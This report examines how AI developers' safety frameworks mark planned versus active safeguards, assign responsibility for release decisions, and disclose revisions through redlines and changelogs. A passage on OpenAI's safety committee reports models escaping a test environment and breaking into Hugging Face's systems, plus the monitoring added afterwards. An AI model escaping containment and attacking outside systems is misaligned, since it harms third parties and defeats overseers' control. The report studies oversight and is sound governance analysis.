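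Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. Karnofsky adds that a goal can change a company's behaviour without being strictly binding. Strong filters require work from many teams with different priorities, and a public goal gives them a common reason to cooperate because missing it would be embarrassing. He believes Anthropic's earlier policy worked this way for the ASL-3 filters, but that the more distant levels had much less effect because there was no plausible way to meet their security requirements in time without pausing development or something close to it.

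He also argues that a firm commitment can tie a company to the wrong measure. In his view, Anthropic's focus on preventing theft of its weights may have led it to neglect many small, ordinary security improvements. In the change of 5 May, Anthropic delayed a study of extreme security to speed up the ordinary improvements, which is the kind of flexibility he wants. A binding deadline would have made the delay harder, even if delaying was the safer choice.

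In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about model releases, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its arguments for safety are good enough. He finds the distinction between goals and commitments unhelpful because, in his view, neither is binding. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's LessWrong essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly argues that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. This criticism applies as much to Anthropic's old policy as to the new one, so the change of wording may have removed less protection than it seems.

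Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that it could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals. This seems a sensible compromise, because a company can decide how many people work on research even though it cannot guarantee that the research will succeed.

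The record so far gives each side some support. Anthropic published several shortfalls that a company that only wanted good grades would have left out. But it also assigned all the grades itself, and outsiders can do little to check its reasons for a delay. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it cannot achieve it. In May it attributed the delay to a change of priorities, but a company that had fallen behind could say the same. The Roadmap is useful for following the direction of Anthropic's work, but it is a poor basis for assuming that a particular safeguard will exist on a particular date.

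### How other companies mark future measures

When Anthropic introduced the Roadmap, Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would adopt the idea. The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta present future measures less systematically. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares these frameworks with the EU Code, using OpenAI's April version, Meta's July version and Google DeepMind's September version. Stelling and colleagues quote passages from the three frameworks that show some of the differences.

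**OpenAI** staff compile information on the "planned safeguards" needed to reduce the risk of severe harm into an internal Safeguards Report. For major releases, the company promises to publish information including the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead. That list does not specifically include planned safeguards, so the public may never see which ones were not yet in place when the company assessed the model.

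**Google DeepMind** says it is "actively researching approaches" to the risk of losing control of a model, but does not identify them or estimate when they might be ready. It also made one measure less certain. In the previous version of its framework, the company said it "will" update its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In the September 2025 version, it said it "may" do so if its monitoring after release makes this necessary.

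**Meta's** threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Before concluding that any safeguard is due, a reader therefore needs to know what other tools an attacker could use, as well as what Meta's model can do.

None of these passages gives a date. They fit a wider pattern in the twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, writing for SaferAI, found that companies often commit to "developing" mitigations without specifying them in advance. Their examples include Anthropic's earlier policy, in which the company promised to develop plans for auditing its security programme, and Google DeepMind's "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". The finding describes a tendency, without a count of the commitments that take this form.

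The study's scores suggest one reason for this. A company that adopted the best practice in the industry would score 74 per cent on protecting its models from theft, but only 40 per cent on safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues think this may be because security teams can borrow established methods from cybersecurity, while misuse safeguards for AI have no such precedent. The median score for measures against loss of control was only 6 per cent, and nobody yet knows what will work there. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a low score does not prove that a safeguard is missing.

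A company that is unsure about methods has good reason not to promise a particular safeguard, but it can still set a date for the next step. Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but it set a deadline for the inventory and promised to decide what to do next within two weeks of completing it.

### Classifying a statement by its status

The invented company with the biology filter could write each of the following sentences in its framework. They cover similar subjects but give the reader very different amounts of protection.

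| Sentence | Status | What the reader knows about protection today |
|---|---|---|
| "Since 16 March, the biology filter has screened every answer from our public model." | In force | The filter is running on the public model. |
| "By 30 November, two employees will have to approve any copying of model weights." | Planned with a date | This rule does not apply yet. The reader can check again in December. |
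| "We are developing a system to detect theft by employees." | Planned without a date | The system is unfinished and may never be ready. |
| "If a model reaches Level 3, we will keep its weights off the internet." | Conditional | Nothing has to happen until a model reaches Level 3. |
| "We may ask outside experts to test the filter again." | Discretionary | The company can do this or not, and would keep its word either way. |
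| "All developers should protect their models against theft by governments." | Recommendation to others | The company has not said that it does this or will do it. |

To classify a sentence, a reader can first check who is supposed to act. If the actor is "all developers" or "the industry", the sentence is a recommendation, even when it appears in the company's own policy. The reader can then look for words that leave the company a choice, such as "may" or "where appropriate", and then for conditions that begin with "if" or "once". The remaining sentences describe measures that are in force, planned with a date, or planned without one.

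Conditional sentences need careful reading because they leave out whether the company is ready. The invented company might already have computers that are cut off from the internet, or it might need two years to build them. In the second case, the safeguard would not be in place if a model reached Level 3 next month. One item in the EU Code has the same gap. It requires a framework to outline the safeguards that a company "would need to implement" at each tier, but not to report how many of them already exist.

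A present-tense sentence in a framework can state a rule rather than describe current practice, so a cautious reader would not count "We screen all answers for dangerous biology" as a safeguard in force without a start date or a test result. Some sentences, such as Anthropic's promise to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, combine a safeguard in force with a commitment about the future and are best split into those two parts.

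### A record that would remove the doubt

A company could spare its readers this work by giving the same few facts about every safeguard. The invented company might publish the entry below on 1 September 2026 for an alarm that detects unusual copying of model weights.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | In force at the first data centre; planned at the second |
| Date | Running since 4 August 2026 at the first; due on 30 November 2026 at the second |
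| Coverage | All models stored at the first data centre, including unreleased ones |
| Evidence | In August, an outside firm made 12 attempts to copy weights there, and the alarm detected 11 |
| Last period's plan | In March, we planned to cover both data centres by 30 June. We finished the first five weeks late because the alarm kept reacting to routine backups. We then postponed the second until we had fixed the fault. |

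The status and date each have two parts because the safeguard is in force at the first data centre and only planned for the second. A single label of "in force" would overstate the company's protection, and "planned" would understate it. The coverage and evidence apply only to the first data centre, so the company cannot use a good test result there to suggest that the second is also safe.

Companies have the most reason to leave out the last field because it records their delays, but it also helps readers judge the next plan. If a company was five weeks late in one place and five months late in another, a customer can allow for the fact that it might miss its November date too. If the company drops the second alarm, the entry should remain for one more period with the status "abandoned" and a reason. Otherwise the plan would disappear from the next edition, and only readers who had kept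 the previous edition would notice.

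## Who is responsible for safety decisions, and how changes in that are recorded

The invented system card names the head of safeguards as responsible for the biology filter, but not who decided that the filter was good enough for the model's release. Suppose that a large customer had wanted the model in January, two months before the theft protection was ready, and the head of product had proposed an exception to the rule. The company's framework should let a reader answer four questions about what would happen next:

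- Who assesses the risk, and do they work for the head of product?
- Who can approve the release, and who can stop it?
- Who checks that these people follow the framework?
- If the company breaks its own rule, who hears of it: the board, the staff, a regulator or the public?

A statement such as "senior leaders review every release" gives readers very little information about who is responsible for safety decisions. They cannot tell whether those leaders can block a release, or whether anyone without a stake in the launch takes part in the review.

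### Four responsibilities in the EU Code

SB 53 requires a company to describe its internal governance practices but lets the company decide what they are. Commitment 8 of the European Commission's Code is more specific. Measure 8.1 divides managing severe risks into four responsibilities, and the company's framework must describe who holds them. A company is presumed to have fulfilled the measure if it follows the arrangement in the last column of this table, as appropriate for its risks.

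| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research or product, and managers under them |
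| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking the company's risk management, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Giving the board or another independent body assurance that the company's risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with the support of internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones |

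In the hypothetical company, the head of product would be responsible for the new model's risks, because the head of product makes the everyday decisions that create those risks and should not be able to treat safety as somebody else's job. The chief risk officer, who has no product to launch, can assess the model with less temptation to find it safe than the head of product, who wants the release.

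Companies may arrange these responsibilities differently to suit their structure. The Code lists five levels where companies can place them: the board in its supervisory role, the executives, the operational teams, and any internal and external assurance providers. Smaller companies can give oversight to a single board member. The Code also allows one management body to both run and supervise a company, so a reader has to check whether the executives sit on the committee that oversees them.

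Measure 8.1 does not expressly require a company to name who can stop a release. "Oversight" could mean the power to refuse a release or only the right to receive reports. The AI Office can find out more from the Model Report, but the public may not be able to.

People with these responsibilities also need resources. Under Measure 8.2, the management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to them. Measure 8.3 covers risk culture, and one of its suggested indicators is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Publishing a company's survey results each year would give outsiders comparable data, which is rare in this area.

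Under the Code, a company must report a serious incident to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. If the company fails to follow its own framework, it records the failure in its regular assessment of that framework. Measures 1.3 and 1.4 do not expressly require it to send this assessment to the AI Office, so regulators could remain unaware of a failure that harmed nobody unless they asked about it.

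Companies wrote their first frameworks under the Code with little guidance on these roles. On 28 October 2026, the EU Publications Office issued the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8 and what companies should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets each rule using the ordinary meaning of the words, related law, the rule's purpose, and two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (a rule should have practical effect). It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to set implementation priorities, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The checklist should make it easier to tell an incomplete allocation of roles from an unusual one. It may also make later frameworks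 look better than earlier ones, even at companies whose decisions have not changed.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's voluntary policy contains a fairly complete account of who makes safety decisions. Under version 3.4 (July 2026), internal experts assess the risks, draft the Risk Report and ask colleagues to look for its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether related plans for development or release can go ahead. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree.

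The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer also approves releases, reviews major contracts, interprets unclear passages of the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. This concentrates a lot of power in one post. The policy also allows the officer to run research or products, whereas the EU Code's model arrangement would bar a chief risk officer from doing so.

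Anthropic limits the problem by letting staff report a possible breach, anonymously if they wish, to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer must also go to a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports and prompt notice of any that Anthropic has substantiated and that involve a material safety risk. Under the policy, Anthropic "may" notify the public but is not required to.

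Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both rank above the chief executive and the officer. Anthropic set up the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision on a Risk Report after the executives have made it.

As an exception, both the board and the Trust must approve the report when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose (marginal risk). This rule is useful because a company under commercial pressure could easily persuade itself that a dangerous release changes nothing. But the executives write the report, so they have considerable influence over whether the argument appears to play a "major role" in it.

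### What Anthropic changed, and what reasons it gave

Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must now also get the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects and brief the Trust regularly.

The Trust's power to request an external review matters most while Anthropic's models are below the policy's highest threshold. Without a request, the policy requires a review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research, as the policy defines it, and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The Trust can request a review when neither condition applies. It also approves the reviewers, which makes it harder for Anthropic to choose a sympathetic one.

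However, the Trust can only accept or reject reviewers Anthropic proposes, the review may be private, and the April change did not let the Trust stop a release. Someone who read only that the Trust had gained "powers" over external review could overestimate its control.

Anthropic recorded the change on its updates page and in the policy's changelog, and published a redline. Neither entry gives a reason for the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Trust had asked for more authority, a dispute had arisen over a reviewer, or the company had noticed a gap. Anthropic has explained other governance changes better, as the table shows.

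| Date | Change | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | The policy no longer relies on tests that the board approves in advance | The most accurate tests change too often |
| 24 March 2026 | Anthropic published a new policy on reporting breaches, with more channels and a way for staff to make informal inquiries | Partly to match version 3.0; no reason for the extra channels |
| 2 April 2026 | A change in how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports | Described only as mostly a clarification |
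| 29 April 2026 | New powers and regular briefings for the Trust | None |
| 8 July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows |

On its updates page, Anthropic described the 2 April changes as two clarifications and some smaller edits for style and clarity, without mentioning internal feedback. The policy's changelog lists a change concerning internal feedback but does not explain it. A reader would have to compare the two versions of the policy to find out whether criticism from Anthropic's staff now carried more or less weight.

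In July, Anthropic gave a sensible reason for restricting the complete reports, but the restriction limits how many employees can tell whether the public version leaves out too much. The policy relies partly on employees to object when it does. Two hundred people is still a large group, but the policy does not specify who selects them, which would matter if the company left out the teams most likely to object.

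### OpenAI's advisory group and safety committee

OpenAI's main safety bodies are the internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations, and a board committee, which can delay a release. The advisory group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the first framework, the Preparedness team did the technical work and sent the group regular reports. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the group oversees the framework and recommends the level and type of safeguards. It sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, according to OpenAI's (2025) account of its voluntary commitments.

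OpenAI formed its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. At first, the committee could only make recommendations. In September, OpenAI removed Altman from the committee and made Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, its chair. Altman's removal made the committee much more independent, since the chief executive no longer helped to oversee the company's safety. According to Fortune (2024), the committee also gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

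In October 2025, OpenAI restructured as a for-profit public benefit corporation formally controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised, in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations when making safety decisions. Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, although he could attend all of the corporation's board meetings. The agreements made it harder for OpenAI to change these arrangements on its own.

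According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for strong nonprofit control of OpenAI, the committee can require the corporation to take safety measures, including halting a release. But OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security" issues. The group has asked the company to publish the contractual wording and the board resolution that define the committee's authority. Without these documents, outsiders can't tell how far that authority extends.

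In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI added the board of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as an overseer of severe risks for European purposes. The framework's section on responsibility does not assign ownership, monitoring or assurance to particular posts, or explain whether the Irish directors can stop a release. The full version for the AI Office may include these details.

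For more detail, the section refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so its account of who makes safety decisions predated the restructuring. It left out the safety committee's move to the nonprofit's board and the committee's power under the agreements to stop a release.

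OpenAI specifies how it will change the newer framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the head of Preparedness and the general counsel are among those who can propose an update, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material updates to the safety committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but it is unclear whether either has to agree. It promises to publish the changes and their justifications within 30 days. At Anthropic, the board must approve every change to the voluntary policy after consulting the Trust.

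### Changes that did not appear in a framework

Readers would have learned little about some important events from OpenAI's frameworks and changelogs. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and moved the remaining members into other research less than ten days before it announced the safety committee in May 2024. The public learned of this from the press, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left.

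In 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced that he was leaving the company, according to Not For Private Gain. The head of safety systems is one of the people who can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, but the framework lists the position rather than the person who holds it, so OpenAI did not need to revise the text. A company whose framework lists only positions could replace everyone responsible for safety without recording the change in its changelog.

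The best evidence that OpenAI's committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This suggests that the committee is more than a formality, though the evidence comes from its own chair and does not include the models, the dates or the reasons.

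Not For Private Gain is less confident that the committee hears of problems in time. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The campaigners could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about this or about earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. But the committee's power to delay releases does not prevent an attack that begins during testing. To prevent one, it would have needed to hear the warnings early enough to demand other measures.

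The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff, though such staff may exist without having been disclosed. The group also complained that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to name a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would join its board and the safety committee. He will attend the corporation's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement.

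### What the frameworks leave out

Google DeepMind gives committees a large role. The February 2025 version of its framework said that "appropriate" governance bodies would review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Its examples were the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework did not specify which of them would decide in a particular case or what would happen if they disagreed.

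Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, found it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. The median score for governance was 20 per cent, while a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75 per cent, the largest gap in the study's four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow established governance practices from other industries, as they can for security. If so, most of the twelve could have described their decisions much better without new research.

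The twelve companies scored particularly badly on independent checks. Their median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 per cent. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role. The other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored 0 per cent. Seven of the twelve also scored 0 per cent on internal audit. According to the study, such mechanisms help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries.

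These scores predate the changes of 2026. Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they scored the presence of a commitment, not its quality. A large company may get no credit for internal auditors who examine its AI safety work if its framework doesn't mention them, and another may earn points for a risk officer whose advice the chief executive ignores.

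## How companies publish a revision and the reasons for it

When a company appoints a risk officer, raises a threshold or drops a test, it revises its framework, and people who relied on the old text need to know what changed. Most depend on the company's own account, because a framework can run to more than 40 pages and companies often reorganise the text as they revise it, which makes the two versions hard to compare line by line.

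### The legal duties

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and publicly justify material changes. The European Commission's Code requires a changelog for every update and has a similar rule for Model Reports.

| | SB 53 | EU Code: framework (Measures 1.3 and 1.4) | EU Code: Model Report (Measures 7.6 and 7.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that it is not following it | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions, or sooner if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold |
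| Changes covered | Material modifications | Any update | Any update |
| What the company must add | A justification | A changelog describing how and why the framework changed, a version number and a date | The same three things |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update | Five business days after the company confirms the update; the AI Office may accept a delay of up to 15 |
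| Who receives it | The public | The AI Office | The AI Office |

SB 53 does not define a "material modification", so the company initially decides whether it must justify a change. It can apparently follow a new rule for up to 30 days before publishing it. It does not have to list the changes or keep the old version online, but readers can check the revision against the company's own rules for updating its framework. The law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk probably covers justifications too, so a company could violate it by presenting a cost-saving measure as a scientific improvement.

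The EU Code gives examples of events that should prompt an early review, such as a near miss with a similar model or a safeguard becoming much less effective. Its rule for Model Reports is stricter when the company itself causes the change. If a company gives a released model powerful new tools that undermine the company's case for accepting the risk, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before customers get the tools. The Code does not expressly require companies to include the changelog in their public summaries.

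These duties apply to the framework a company uses to comply with the law, so OpenAI and Anthropic can revise their voluntary frameworks under their own rules. However, both promised at Seoul to explain changes publicly.

### Why a framework changed and what changed in it

Zhu distinguishes two things that an account of a revision can contain: a justification, which explains why the framework changed, and an enumeration, which lists each commitment that changed and in which direction.

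Suppose the invented company with the biology filter raises its Level 2 threshold. Its published justification could be, "We have updated our biology thresholds because better tests now give us a more accurate picture of what models can do." The enumeration would be, "We have raised the Level 2 threshold from 30 to 40 per cent of volunteers." Only the enumeration lets readers see that the company's latest model, with which 36 per cent of volunteers succeeded, would no longer count as Level 2. Under the new threshold, the company could have released that model without waiting for the theft protection.

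The list of changes is not enough for readers to judge the new threshold, though. The old threshold was set when 10 per cent of volunteers succeeded with only a search engine. If search engines have improved so much that 20 per cent now succeed without the model, a threshold of 40 per cent may be reasonable. Readers need to know the company's reason for the change to consider that possibility, and they need the new figure of 20 per cent to check it.

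SB 53 requires only the justification for a change. The EU Code's phrase "how and why" seems to cover both the change and the justification, but Zhu argues that a company can satisfy it by naming a whole class of changes, for example by writing that it has made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive. The AI Office could insist on more, since signatories are to interpret the Code's measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce severe risks. The office also receives the full text of each version, so it can find the details that a vague changelog omits, though this takes time. Members of the public who see only a summary cannot do the same.

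### Redlines

Zhu examined whether and how seven companies explained 19 revisions. Five revisions, all by Anthropic, came with a redline, six with an itemised changelog and four with a prose narrative. Zhu found no account of the other four.

When Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, the redline marked 15 passages. Zhu found that six were editorial, such as the new version number and date, and that the other nine produced five material changes. Four of these changes weakened a commitment and one added a new one. The other 56 of the policy's 61 commitments stayed the same.

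Anthropic wrote that neither of the two clarifications on its updates page significantly changed the substance. One concerned the threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace. This removed an ambiguity, but it may also have made the threshold harder to reach. Progress depends on computing power as well as researchers, so a model would probably double researchers' productivity before it doubled the overall pace.

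Anthropic changed the comparison it uses to decide whether a Risk Report must include an internal model, but neither the updates page nor the policy's changelog mentioned the change. A redline shows every edit without explaining it, so a reader who found the change there would have to work out whether the new comparison brings in more models or fewer.

Redlines are especially useful for exposing small edits with large effects. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic amended a footnote on which attackers the ASL-3 security standard has to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, explained it on its updates page and published a redline. If a company had mentioned only "minor edits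 to footnotes", its customers would have believed that the standard covered more employees than it did.

A redline is much less useful after a complete rewrite because it marks almost every line. Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, and explained the changes in prose.

### Itemised changelogs

An itemised changelog can be easier to read than a redline, but its value depends on what the company includes. The changelog in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has twelve items, and several give the reason for the change. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had played no practical part in its work. It also stopped testing safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, a method it now called flawed, and began to assess each safeguard separately.

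In item 4, OpenAI moved persuasion risk out of the framework and explained how it would handle it instead, including with rules against using its products for political campaigning. Such a clear entry makes public scrutiny easy. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change in Fortune the next day.

Item 11 is harder to understand. OpenAI wrote that it would "clarify" its focus on marginal risk and outline its approach to "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another developer released a dangerous system. Under the framework itself, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.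 Zhu counts this change as announced, which seems generous, because readers could not learn from item 11 that safeguards could become weaker.

According to Zhu, the list's twelve items omit two other changes. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The 2025 version provides for independent testing only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". Under a new footnote, models derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. This covers models that OpenAI has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) or compressed.

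OpenAI introduced its list of changes to the Preparedness Framework with the words "Key changes include", so it did not claim the list was complete, but readers cannot tell from it how much is missing. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the list as a changelog. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasised a "sharper focus" and "stronger requirements".

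Meta was much more direct about an uncomfortable change. In the changelog in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, dated 7 April 2026, Meta states that it changed its response to a High-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its response to a Critical-risk model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The wording makes clear that Meta may now proceed where it previously could not, if it can reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower.

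Meta also made its thresholds easier to reach. A model used to count as High or Critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat, but now it only has to "substantially contribute" to one. More models will probably reach the High level as a result, but that will no longer rule out their release. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is a fair description of the wider coverage but a poor one of the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

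Meta promises in its framework that the changelog will record a justification for each update, but the log gives none for abandoning the rule against release. One possible defence is that a dangerous model with strong safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker model with none. If this was Meta's reason, adding a sentence to say so would have allowed readers to ask for evidence that the safeguards were strong enough.

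In February 2026, by contrast, Microsoft gave a reason for a change without stating its direction. It had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so "at least every twelve months". According to Zhu, Microsoft's changelog describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader could easily assume that new laws had made Microsoft review its framework more often. The stated reason also doesn't explain why Microsoft wanted a longer interval. SB 53 and the EU Code both require at least one review a year, which a company with discussions every six months could already meet.

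### Narratives and missing accounts

Google DeepMind explained version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, in a blog post. According to Zhu, the company wrote that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability thresholds. In the old version, a model reached the threshold for accelerating AI research if it led to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new wording is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

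Google DeepMind removed the years 2020 to 2024, which were part of the definition even if "2x" was only an example. Without them, a reader does not know which period to use for comparison. The company also changed "Can or has been used" to "Has been used". Read literally, the new wording means that a model reaches the threshold only after it has accelerated progress, though a warning would be more useful beforehand. A reader told only that the company had sharpened its definitions would not expect either change.

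Narratives are useful for explaining how several changes fit together, but they also make it easy for a company to describe the purpose of a revision without listing its effects. For version 3.1, in April 2026, Google DeepMind put a six-item list in the framework itself. The list is less than half as long as the post for version 3.0, but Zhu could identify a larger share of the changes from it.

Zhu found no account of any of xAI's four revisions. One of them, in June 2026, removed a numerical criterion for releasing a model. The old version required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The new version instead refers to acceptance criteria for each risk that include a safety margin. The old limit was lax, since a model could lie in almost half of the test cases and still pass. But outsiders could run the test and check the result against that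 limit, which they can't do with an unspecified margin.

The new wording resembles the language of the EU Code, so xAI may have been adapting its framework to European rules. It could have said so in one line. The company had signed the Seoul commitments, and SB 53 had been in effect for six months. If the revision contained a material modification in the legal sense, xAI owed the public a justification by the end of July. Zhu did not find one. It may still exist, but it does little for the public if a researcher cannot find it.

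### Reasons without a new text

Unusually, OpenAI announced its reasons for a revision before publishing the revision itself. On 18 August 2026, it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published the same day, named two recent developments that had underscored the risks: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

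OpenAI had already begun to change its practice. According to Constantin, a new system had monitored all use of Astra with tools since 7 August. It was designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and required about 20 per cent more computing power. OpenAI also made the system mandatory for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its most capable models. The company admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a better explanation for a revision than most companies publish, because it identifies a specific failure and the measure taken in response.

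In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. When OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra had become the first to do so, it had not updated the framework, and the link to it still led to the April 2025 announcement. "Expect" is weaker than "will", and OpenAI described Astra's safeguards in its posts, but someone who consulted only the framework would not have found the new monitoring requirement. An early announcement is most useful if the company also publishes a draft, so that outsiders can object before it makes the change.

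### Files replaced under the same version label

Companies have also changed a document's text without changing its version label. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way. Most of the differences were harmless. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft restored missing letters in some words. Google DeepMind later corrected a link and added a page about the correction to the file, which is a simple way to handle such edits.

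By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* with a different file that had the same version number. Zhu considers two of the differences material. The original applied to Meta's forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The replacement omitted "match or", so it no longer covered a model exactly as capable as the best competing model. Meta also changed the test for withholding a model to refer to a "threat scenario" instead of a "catastrophic outcome".

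Two people could therefore both have quoted version 1.1 correctly and still disagreed about which models it covered. Meta's 2026 changelog does not resolve the disagreement. It lists only one earlier version, dated 3 February 2025, and describes the old definition as covering models that "exceed" the most advanced ones, which was the wording of the replacement file. A reader of the changelog would conclude that Meta had never promised to cover models that only matched their competitors.

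The record does not show why Meta made the edit, and Meta may have regarded it as a correction. Either way, a company can avoid unlabelled replacements by giving every changed file a new number, even if only from 1.1 to 1.1.1, and keeping the old file online. It can also publish each file's hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if even one character is altered. Zhu stored a hash for every document in the study, so other researchers can confirm that they are reading the same text. The EU Code's rules on updates should prevent unlabelled replacements in the copies that signatories give to the AI Office.

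### A complete entry

The invented company has been testing its biology filter every month and now wants to test it less often. A full entry in its changelog could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old text | "We will test the biology filter every month." |
| New text | "We will test the biology filter within a week of any change to it, and at least every three months." |
| Direction | Weaker while the filter stays the same, because three months can pass without a test. Stronger after a change, because a test must follow within a week. |
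| Reason | Each test takes our safeguards team four days. We want to spend that time where we have found problems. |
| Evidence | We ran eight monthly tests from January to August 2026. The filter's score fell by more than one percentage point twice, both times in the first test after we had changed it. |
| Approver | The board's risk committee approved the change on 14 September 2026. The head of safeguards proposed it, and the chief risk officer supported it. |
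| Date of effect | 1 October 2026 |

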